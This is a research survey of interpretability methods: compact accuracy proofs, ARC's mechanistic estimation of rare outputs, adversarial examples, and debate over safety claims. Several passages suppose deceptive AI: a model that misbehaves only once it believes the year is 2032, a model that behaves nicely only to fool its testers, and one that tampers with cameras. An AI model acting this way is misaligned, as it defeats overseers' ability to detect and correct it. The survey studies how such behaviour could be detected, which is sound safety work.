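*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) certifies accuracy. Its main task uses the 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, a network must name the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both. The proof first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because the task is symmetric, the idealised network's logit for the correct answer leads the next highest by the same amount on all 14,400 pairs, so running it on one pair is enough to find that lead. The proof then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the idealised lead is 10 logits and the differences can reduce it by at most 4, the real network must be right.

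This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half it certified nothing. Many of those networks departed from the explanation, for instance by lacking some of the neurons it requires. An earlier explanation of the same task gave a bound of 0% for every network.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by any other method. Wu and colleagues consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation, but caution that a poor one may only mean that someone translated the explanation into a proof too pessimistically. The interventions that had seemed to support the earlier explanation were weaker evidence, because they gave similar results on a network for which it can't be true.

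### Attempts on language models

All these proofs required people to work out an argument for each task by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes to automate this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that represents a network's activity at many layers with one set of features. The proof follows the crosscoder's error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error,

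where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 at every layer, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1,000 after 20 layers.

The new error arises partly because several features act on the same neuron, while the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. The resulting bound was vacuous for the whole model, though not within a single MLP layer. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60% and barely worsened its reconstruction of the model's activity, so some of the overlap depends on the choice of features.

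In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) instead certify how closely a transcoder or sparse autoencoder matches the layer it replaces. Their bounds cover a whole region of activations around a sentence and its variants with synonyms. In GPT-2, both the certified gap between the two and the largest gap found by direct search grew in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder to lower the bound reduced its certified gap by about 90%. However, the method checks one layer at a time and can't yet follow the region from the prompt through the full model.

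Nobody seems to have proved a useful bound on the accuracy of a complete language model, even a small one. Size is part of the difficulty, but Gross and colleagues' method also requires a formal rule for scoring each output. Such a rule is easy to write for checking whether an output is the largest number, but very hard to write for checking whether it contains dangerous instructions.

### What a bound over a fixed distribution guarantees

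The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average over all 16.8 million inputs, each counted equally. About 790,000 inputs remain uncertified, although the models get nearly all of them right. If half of a user's inputs came from this group, the guaranteed accuracy would fall to 50%, and someone trying to cause errors could choose inputs only from this group.

The details of the proof are more useful than its bound on average accuracy. The program works through the inputs in groups, so anyone who knows how often each group will occur can calculate a new bound for those frequencies. The certified inputs also stay certified however often they occur. A worst-case guarantee would require certifying every input in the set.

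Even choosing the input distribution is hard for language. Almost all random strings of tokens are gibberish, so a bound averaged over all possible strings would barely restrict what a model does with real text. A bound over a fixed collection of real texts is more relevant but covers nothing outside the collection.

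## Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

A proof must allow for the worst combination of the small effects it leaves out. ARC would instead estimate how those effects probably combine. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of the network's loss, meaning one deduced from the weights without running the network on samples. The same idea applies to other quantities, such as accuracy or the chance of a harmful output.

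ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because only a program will use it. Thousands of overlapping heuristics are then no obstacle in principle. But the explanation may not compress the network at all, and someone who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer may learn nothing from it.

### The presumption of independence

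The estimates rely on the presumption of independence: quantities are treated as unrelated until someone finds a structure that connects them. ARC's example is a circuit that checks two pairs of inputs, x₁ with x₂ and x₂ with x₃, and outputs 1 if both inputs in each pair are 1. If each input is 1 half the time, each pair passes a quarter of the time. Treating the pairs as unrelated gives an average output of ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. But the pairs share x₂, so the circuit outputs 1 whenever all three inputs are 1, and the true average is 1/8. An explanation that includes the shared input corrects the estimate.

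The same reasoning applies to heuristics. In a constructed example, 100 heuristics each add 0.1 to the right answer's logit on half of all inputs, and the runner-up always has a logit of 3.95. If the heuristics are independent, their total averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the network is wrong on about 2% of inputs. If all 100 respond to the same pattern, they are all active or all inactive, so the network is wrong on half of inputs. The estimate requires knowing which heuristics tend to be active together, but not a label for any of them.

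ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that a network's unchecked behaviour resembles the behaviour someone has checked. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, and a first analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. A researcher then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts only the inputs that the researcher tried. This seems too low, but ARC expects that if the network really always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimate should rise only when someone provides that explanation.

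### Competing with random sampling

Since a mechanistic estimate can be this far off, ARC needed a standard for judging one. It chose random sampling. Averaging the outputs on N random inputs gives an expected squared error of

variance of the output / N.

The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic method can estimate the network's behaviour at least as well as sampling N runs, in about the same time. The method must be given a suitable explanation of the network, no longer than roughly the size of the network itself.

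This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input, called the context, and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over random contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

ARC's argument for the principle starts from a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple analysis suggests that the circuit outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a difference that sampling could detect with about 10,000 runs. The difference might arise because different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs. An explanation can include this reuse and correct the estimate. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. There is no deeper reason for that figure, but once the explanation identifies the ten bits, the method can check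 every combination.

In the second case, a method that has time for only 512 runs can do little better than sampling. ARC hopes for much larger gains in networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe, while estimating each condition separately and multiplying takes about 3 million runs. But the product would be far too low if a single cause could bring about all three conditions, as a scheming model might.

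### Passing statistics from layer to layer

The clearest success so far is with untrained MLPs, whose weights are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to use the particular weights of each network to estimate its average output over random inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

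The method describes the activity in each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' means, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian, such as lopsidedness, and are zero for a Gaussian. Starting from the known distribution of the inputs, the method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. It can calculate the effect of multiplying by a weight matrix exactly, but it has to approximate the effect of the ReLU steps, which set negative values to zero.

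In this constructed example, two neurons receive Gaussian inputs with a covariance of 0.1:

| | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each neuron | 0 | 0.399 |
| Variance of each neuron | 1 | 0.341 |
| Covariance | 0.1 | 0.0258 |

The new covariance comes from a series in powers of the old one, c. For these means and variances it begins

0.5² c + ½ × 0.399² c² + … = 0.025 + 0.0008 + … = 0.0258.

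Now suppose a neuron in the next layer receives 0.8 times the first neuron's output minus 0.5 times the second's. Its input has a mean of 0.3 × 0.399 = 0.120 and a variance of

0.8² × 0.341 + 0.5² × 0.341 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.0258 = 0.283.

If the program treats this input as Gaussian, it estimates the neuron's average output after ReLU as 0.277. The true average is 0.239. The estimate is off because a weighted sum of two ReLU outputs isn't Gaussian. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of outputs, so the sum is much closer to Gaussian. Tracking higher-order cumulants corrects for part of the remaining difference.

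The series works well for two different neurons because their covariance is usually small. A single neuron's variance corresponds to c = 1, where the later terms matter more. The first term alone would give 0.25 instead of 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate such variances exactly and make similar corrections at higher orders. Without these corrections, making the networks wider no longer reduced the error.

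This method summarises the combined distribution of the small effects in the long tail, instead of ranking them or discarding them one by one, as with a list of virtual weights. For random weights, a few orders of cumulants are a good enough summary.

### Accuracy, rare events and training

The squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width and K is the highest order of cumulant. The team proved that, for networks of fixed depth, its best algorithm can reach a given small error n times faster than sampling as the width grows. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLU comes from experiments.

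In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, using the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once the team included fourth-order cumulants. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) adds that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

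The team also tested rare events by estimating how often a value in the last layer exceeds 3. Sampling N times is useless for events much rarer than one in N. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples, the cumulant method had a typical error of under 30% for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,700, or about two in a million. It beat all the alternatives the team tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,700.

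Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can also replace samples in training. The team trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by reducing the estimated difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns.

If such estimates worked for larger models, they might change how those models treat rare dangers. Ordinary training can't correct a disastrous response to an event that never occurs in the samples, but an estimate could include that event. ARC has also started a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random MLPs.

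### AlgZoo and surprise accounting

Trained networks are much harder, even tiny ones. AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained to perform simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on the recurrent networks, which read numbers one at a time, update a small set of neurons after each, and then give the position of the second-largest number.

To decide whether it fully understands a network, ARC uses surprise accounting:

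total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Surprise is measured in bits. A check that had a one-in-two chance of coming out as it did adds 1 bit to the total, and one with a chance of 1 in 2¹¹ adds 11. For a network that chooses between ten positions, estimating 10% accuracy requires no checks, but it leaves the network's high accuracy completely surprising. Checking a huge number of cases one by one would remove that surprise, but the checks themselves would add a great many bits. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

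The smallest network ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and compares two numbers, x₀ and x₁. The difference between its two logits is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on which of several regions the pair of numbers falls into. In four regions, the size of the coefficients guarantees the right answer. In the two others, the coefficients are almost equal, so the network can be wrong only when the numbers are almost equal too. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. ARC's accounts for this explanation are as follows:

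| Item | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them exceed 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Near-equal coefficients in two regions, to 1 part in 2¹¹ | 22 |
| Accuracy, given all of the above | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. But ARC gives no separate measurement of that amount, so the claim of full understanding rests partly on judgement.

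The second network has 32 parameters, handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands this network. Using this understanding, ARC also built a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

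ARC doesn't fully understand the third network, which has 432 parameters and 16 neurons. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Several neurons seem to track the largest number seen so far with one position left out. Leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. In the sequence 3, 9, 5, for example, the maximum is 5 without the 9, but still 9 without the 3 or the 5. A handmade network with 22 neurons computes all ten such maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. But ARC could explain only five of the trained network's neurons this way. Most of the other 11 have many connections, and the explanation ignores approximation errors that grow as more neurons are included.

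Two readers have since described more of this network. One found that the activity of four neurons closely follows a formula with three quantities: the largest number so far, the second largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. The other described the network's state as moving along a spiral whose angle encodes a position, with a smaller correction for whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. The second reader also found that ablating almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, so redundancy isn't the source of the difficulty here. A commenter asked this reader for an estimate of accuracy that used correlations deduced from the weights, and the reader reported getting close but gave no figure.

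These descriptions may well be right, but they don't yet meet ARC's standard, which requires a number that follows from the weights. That standard is useful because it doesn't depend on how convincing an explanation sounds. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough even to match the efficiency of sampling on this network.

### Rare outputs of small transformers

Jacob Hilton and Gabriel Wu also compared estimation from internals directly with other methods on trained language models, in experiments that began in 2024 and are described in *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025). The models were transformers with one to four layers and about a million parameters. The researchers chose a token, such as "tree", to stand for a catastrophe, and estimated how often it would get the highest logit. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers limited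 each method to about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and used a billion runs to measure the true probabilities.

Their best method that used the model's internals splits the activity in the last hidden layer into two parts and assumes they are independent. It runs the model on a sample of inputs, then combines every first part with every second part. A thousand runs give a million combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

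Importance sampling instead draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then reduces their weight to compensate. For example, suppose the word "forest" makes the output "tree" more likely but occurs in only one input in 10,000. If a researcher draws inputs so that half contain "forest", each input containing it should count as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of an input.

Two versions of importance sampling did best, followed by the splitting method, which beat ordinary sampling and a simpler Gaussian method. The comparison only partly tested reading a network's internals, because the splitting method uses only the last hidden layer. The splitting method also runs the model on samples, so it wouldn't meet ARC's current rule for mechanistic estimates. Importance sampling also draws on internals, since it uses gradients to find promising inputs.

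Hilton expects importance sampling to fail in some of the most dangerous cases. Suppose a model behaves well until it gets convincing evidence that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a fake 2032 newspaper that triggers the bad behaviour, so they have no successful input to sample around. They could instead describe a distribution of newspapers with many possible presidents and events, in which a few combinations would be convincing. They might then learn from an estimator that three neurons together would trigger the bad behaviour, even if nobody had found an input that activates all three.

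Since those experiments, ARC has moved to simpler networks and stronger theory. The cumulant method uses every layer, needs no samples, and does far better than ordinary sampling on rare events. But these results come from random MLPs, so they don't overturn the earlier result for trained transformers.

### Trained weights and the missing certificate

The structure that training creates is a problem for the cumulant method. ARC explains that the method starts from a Gaussian and tracks the simplest departures from it, whereas in a trained network a few specific higher-order departures may matter much more. In the constructed example with 100 heuristics, certain groups of heuristics could tend to fail together on unusual inputs. There are some precedents with trained networks, including work from 2022, cited by Wu and colleagues, that trained small models on handwritten digits by passing statistics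 through them, mainly means and covariances. None has an accuracy guarantee comparable to the one for random networks.

An estimate also comes with no guarantee that it is close to the true value. Gross and colleagues' proofs can't overstate a network's accuracy, but the result for random MLPs limits only the average error over many random networks, so the estimate for a particular network could be far too low without any sign of it. A developer could therefore say that a model's estimated chance of disaster on a specified distribution is one in a million, but not that the chance is at most one in a million. The failure rate in deployment may also differ from this estimate.

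*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher's personal account of the agenda, accepts that estimates based on independence can perform terribly. It argues that when independence fails, there must be a structural reason, which someone could add to the explanation. ARC calls the general version of this claim the no-coincidence principle. The principle is a conjecture, and even if it is true, it would not help a developer who has failed to find the reason.

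### Matolcsi's obstacles and ARC's replies

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) doubts that anyone could find the explanations, even if they exist. He worked at ARC until January 2025, and ARC recommends his posts to readers interested in objections. His greatest concern is what he calls empirical regularities. A model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because "Obama" follows "Barack" in its training text, and nothing inside the model explains this further. An explanation has to include some facts like this without explaining them. But if it also includes "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" as an unexplained fact, it can't reveal a model that behaves nicely only to deceive its testers.

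A related obstacle is deciding where to direct the search for explanations. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use its computation to rediscover Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety. Matolcsi saw no plan for directing the search.

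He also points out that some behaviour depends on things outside the network. A model's success at programming may depend on a Python interpreter, and its success at other tasks on people. A natural explanation for why a shop has food is that its staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. But the same kind of explanation for an AI, that it is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond in the vault, fits both an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

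In a 2026 reply to the post, an ARC researcher said that ARC had changed its plan and now wants to explain every fact about a purely computational system, including how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. Only facts about the outside world would come from data, and the method would prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it shouldn't qualify as a basic fact.

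*A Mike's-Eye View* gives another reason for this division. It is safer to learn about the data from samples because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool a model's developers, whereas training may have shaped the model's weights to look good to them.

The reply also no longer chooses which behaviours to explain. A single explanation, about as large as the network, should help with typical questions about it, and the estimator would use more computation to handle unstructured details. This answers the objection about wasted effort only if such an explanation exists and training can produce it. The researcher acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious. The changes shift the difficulty to the earlier step of producing the explanation, which nobody has yet done for a trained network of meaningful size.

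### Advice gathered during training

That earlier step is to find the explanation, which ARC also calls advice. ARC's older post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called this step the natural candidate for the main technical risk. ARC now plans to build the advice while the network trains, updating it after every change to the weights. The estimator would use the advice to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, and training would reduce that estimate. ARC hopes finding the advice would take at most about as long as training, which would roughly double the cost of a model.

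One reason to watch a network train is that its finished weights may be too hard to interpret. Most cryptographers believe someone could scramble a program so that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network this way, reading its weights would not help, but a record of how its structure formed might.

The advice might be a new probability distribution over weights. The cumulant method works when the weights look like typical draws from a known random distribution. Trained weights don't, but they might look like typical draws from a more structured distribution, which the advice would describe. In the example with 100 heuristics, the advice could specify that the heuristics come in ten groups, each with a shared trigger, and treat the remaining variation as random. The estimator would then have to track ten triggers, but it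 wouldn't need a separate explanation for every heuristic.

ARC reported substantial progress in 2025 on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. For these networks, the advice would be a set of tables, built up during training, that describe the network's function. ARC still had to find a way to calculate the estimate from these tables quickly enough. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which advice captures structure, and that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag".

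## Adversarial inputs and the dispute over safety claims

ARC's estimates and most of the proofs described earlier concern inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, but someone who wants a model to fail can choose the input. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets it wrong. Networks that add up many weak signals may be especially vulnerable to such changes, which limits what a developer can claim about their safety.

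### Ten thousand weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. A classifier has to tell apart two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. (A feature here is a property of the input, not a direction inside a network.)

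Take d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation to

1/√10,000 = 0.01.

The mean is now three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time, more often than the strong feature is.

Now suppose an attacker moves every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. This is tiny compared with a feature's normal variation, but the average also moves by 0.06, from 0.03 to −0.03. The same calculation gives the effect of other changes:

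| Change to the weak features | Accuracy of their average |
|---|---|
| None | 99.87% |
| Remove half of them at random | 98.3% |
| Move each by 0.06 in a random direction | 99.86% |
| Move each by 0.03 towards the wrong class | 50% |
| Move each by 0.06 towards the wrong class | 0.13% |

Random changes mostly cancel out, so adding random noise would not reveal the weakness. Ablation would not reveal it either, because the average barely depends on any one feature. A network can therefore keep working despite a lot of damage to its parts and still be easy to attack.

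A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a more accurate classifier must be less robust. On the 5% of ordinary inputs where the strong feature indicates the wrong class, the weak features nearly always indicate the right one. A classifier with 99% accuracy can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of these inputs, because that already accounts for its 1% of errors. Under attack, the weak features indicate the wrong class, so they conflict with the strong feature on the 95% of inputs where it is correct. The classifier again follows the strong feature on at most a fifth of the conflicting inputs, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

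Ordinary training rewards the use of weak features because it minimises the average loss. Adversarial training instead minimises

the average of max L(x + δ, y),

where L is the loss and the maximum covers every change δ that the attacker may make. In this model, adversarial training produces the classifier that relies on the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues designed the task so that no classifier could be both very accurate and robust, but real tasks may allow both. Their attacker can also adjust every feature separately, while someone attacking a language model has to choose tokens, each of which affects many features at once. Still, their example shows that a classifier can have high accuracy and redundancy and fail almost completely under attack.

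### Patterns in images that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues provided the best-known evidence from real image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They took images from CIFAR-10 and, for each one, chose one of the dataset's ten classes at random. They altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, then relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might now have the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.

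They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary ones. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the target class depended on the original class, so every dog might be labelled a cat. A network that relied on the visible features would then get ordinary images wrong, but accuracy on them was still 43.7%. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features, because they predict the class until someone makes a small change to the image.

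This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If the patterns are in the data, separately trained networks can learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to them.

Later work has confirmed the main result but narrowed its interpretation. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the patterns with four training methods, three of which don't use labels. With the least favourable method, networks trained on CIFAR-10 images containing only non-robust features reached 31% of the performance of a network trained on the original images, compared with 79% for images containing only robust features. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to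 a particular training method.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the mislabelling experiment and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. They also found that some attacks don't use such patterns. To identify these attacks, they trained four more networks of the same design from different random starting points. An attack that also affects these networks probably uses patterns in the data, while one that barely affects them exploits a quirk of a single network. Crawford and colleagues call the second kind adversarial bugs, though they expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

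When the attack could change each colour value by up to 3 on a scale of 255, about 40% of the successful attacks hardly affected the other networks, compared with 0.2% when the limit was 8. The team also made images to fool one network but not the others. Training on these adversarial images gave 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy on ordinary images, about chance level. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes returned 86% of the adversarial images to their original class.

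The two kinds of attack need different explanations. Studying the training data may reveal predictive patterns that an attacker could use, but it won't reveal the quirks of one particular set of weights.

### Overlaps that add up under attack

Superposition may be another cause of adversarial examples, because small amounts of interference can add up. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 others. On ordinary inputs, only two of those might be fully active, which adds 0.1, and a small negative bias can cancel that. An attacker who raises all 400 by just 0.05 adds

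400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1,

as much as if the feature itself were fully active.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe this as the difference between average and maximum interference. Ordinary training keeps the average low, but an attacker looks for the maximum. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition but doesn't measure it directly.

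Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks. Their small network compresses the input through a narrow layer with a matrix W and then scores each class by its direction in that layer. If u is the direction for the current class and v the one for the attacker's target, the most effective small change to the input is proportional to

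Wᵀ(v − u).

Attacks found by a standard search closely matched this formula, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature directions became more alike. Image transformers with an added narrow layer also showed the structure the theory predicts.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't necessary. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak features, for example, is vulnerable without superposition. Their formula is a rare explanation that predicts the worst inputs. It depends on overlaps that a shortened explanation might leave out because they contribute little on ordinary inputs.

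### Three claims about safety

A developer could claim that a model's typical behaviour is acceptable, that its failures are rarer than a stated rate, or that a particular failure never occurs. For the classifier with 10,000 weak features, the first two claims can be true on ordinary inputs, but the third is false. It fails on only about one ordinary input in 740, yet an attacker can make it fail almost every time.

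A low failure rate may not be enough either. If a model fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times, the expected number of failures is

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000.

A developer may tolerate a thousand wrong sums but not a thousand sets of usable instructions for a weapon. To expect fewer than one failure over a billion uses, the developer needs a failure rate below one in a billion. A model with a failure rate of one in a million would still have a 5% chance of showing no failures in 3 million random tests. Ruling out a rate of one in a billion with the same confidence takes about 3 billion tests, which is one reason ARC is interested in estimating the probability of rare events without sampling.

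The failure rate also depends on who uses the model. A prompt that occurs once in a billion ordinary uses can become common within a day if someone posts it online. A claim that the model never fails avoids this problem, but it needs a worst-case guarantee, which nobody seems to have for a complete language model.

Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation must be to support any of these claims. In the online dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argues that safety may require "many nines of reliability". By this participant's rough calculation, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a simple word-frequency baseline accounts for a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation that recovers 90% might cover only grammar and common facts, and miss the abilities that make GPT-4 more dangerous.

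The second participant expects models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" with complicated interactions, and so doubts that anyone will reach 99%, but thinks explaining an important part of a model can still be useful because the safety-relevant differences between models may be concentrated in a few places. Both participants would set a very high standard for ruling out deception. The second suggests 99.9% for any attempt to list all of a model's features and show that none is deceptive.

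### Whether complex systems can be explained from the bottom up

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that researchers should expect little from studying neurons and circuits. They compare AI models to weather systems and brains, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and non-linearly. They think AI researchers should start with large-scale patterns, just as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule and psychologists explain a decision without adding up the contribution of every neuron.

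Their argument about compression is relevant to networks with many heuristics. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind. If a paragraph could account for the model's behaviour, the model could probably be much smaller. Shortening an explanation also removes the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and many of the risks lie.

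They also point to a poor track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, hardly changed when researchers randomised some of the network's layers. One neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used different text. Researchers took months to find the parts of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla involved in one task, and those parts worked less well after a slight change in the question format.

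Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies that interpretability has produced practical gains. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better language models. Such gains weaken the claim that the field has achieved almost nothing, but they are improvements in performance, so they don't answer the doubts about safety.

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. They report that this has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. The method avoids listing thousands of weak parts, but the objection about edge cases still applies. A single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit, and could miss a rare kind of dishonesty. AI developers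 also face a problem that meteorologists don't, because attackers can choose inputs to make the developers' predictions fail.

### Partial tools judged by their usefulness

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in 2025, accepts many of these criticisms but keeps the tools that work. In it, the company's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announces that it has stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team says this goal still seems far away because of problems including superposition, self-repair and the errors that remain when autoencoders reconstruct a network's activity. Modern models also work through long conversations and use external tools, which makes their behaviour harder to trace.

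The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are problems that resemble a larger safety problem and have a checkable answer. For example, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. The team also tries simple methods first and develops complicated ones only if those fail.

The team took this approach because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. In 2024 it reduced the autoencoders' reconstruction error without learning how small the error had to be for any practical purpose. It had also expected classifiers built on readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team therefore reduced its work on autoencoders, although they were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. This decision was narrower than the retreat from all mechanistic interpretability that Hendrycks and Hiscott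 describe.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda spoke in favour of probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a network's activity. He wants to use a range of methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

The pragmatic position is strongest when the aim is to find problems. One confirmed example of dangerous behaviour is enough to show that a model is unsafe, even if nobody can explain the rest of it. Showing that no such behaviour exists is much harder with partial tools, and adding more tools helps only if they miss different things. Google DeepMind warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying could score perfectly on a test and still miss real deception.

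### The case for fuller understanding

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he predicts that interpretability will become an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. He imagines a check-up that would probably reveal many kinds of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers now find the prompts that get around a model's safeguards by trial and error. Amodei hopes that looking inside a model might let them block all such prompts systematically and put limits on its possible errors.

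Amodei's stated target for Anthropic is more modest. He wants interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Meeting that target would not be enough to show that a particular failure never occurs. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in the medium-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, gives a different reason to pursue ambitious interpretability. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers know why it works. He compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until the problem disappears, which leaves a fix that may stop working at any time without anyone knowing why.

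Gao also argues that ambitious research does have measurable goals. Researchers can replace a network's activity with values predicted from their explanation and check whether performance falls. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, but thinks this leaves plenty of room for progress. He would start by building a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, then apply the lessons to larger models. He acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible.

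A commenter on Gao's post replied that no person could keep all the details of a large model in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question wouldn't solve this, the commenter argued, because an exact answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it. The commenter once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but now thinks that self-repair and attention heads that lower the right answer's score make those arguments difficult too. If ambitious researchers settle for partial explanations, the commenter sees little difference between them and pragmatic researchers.

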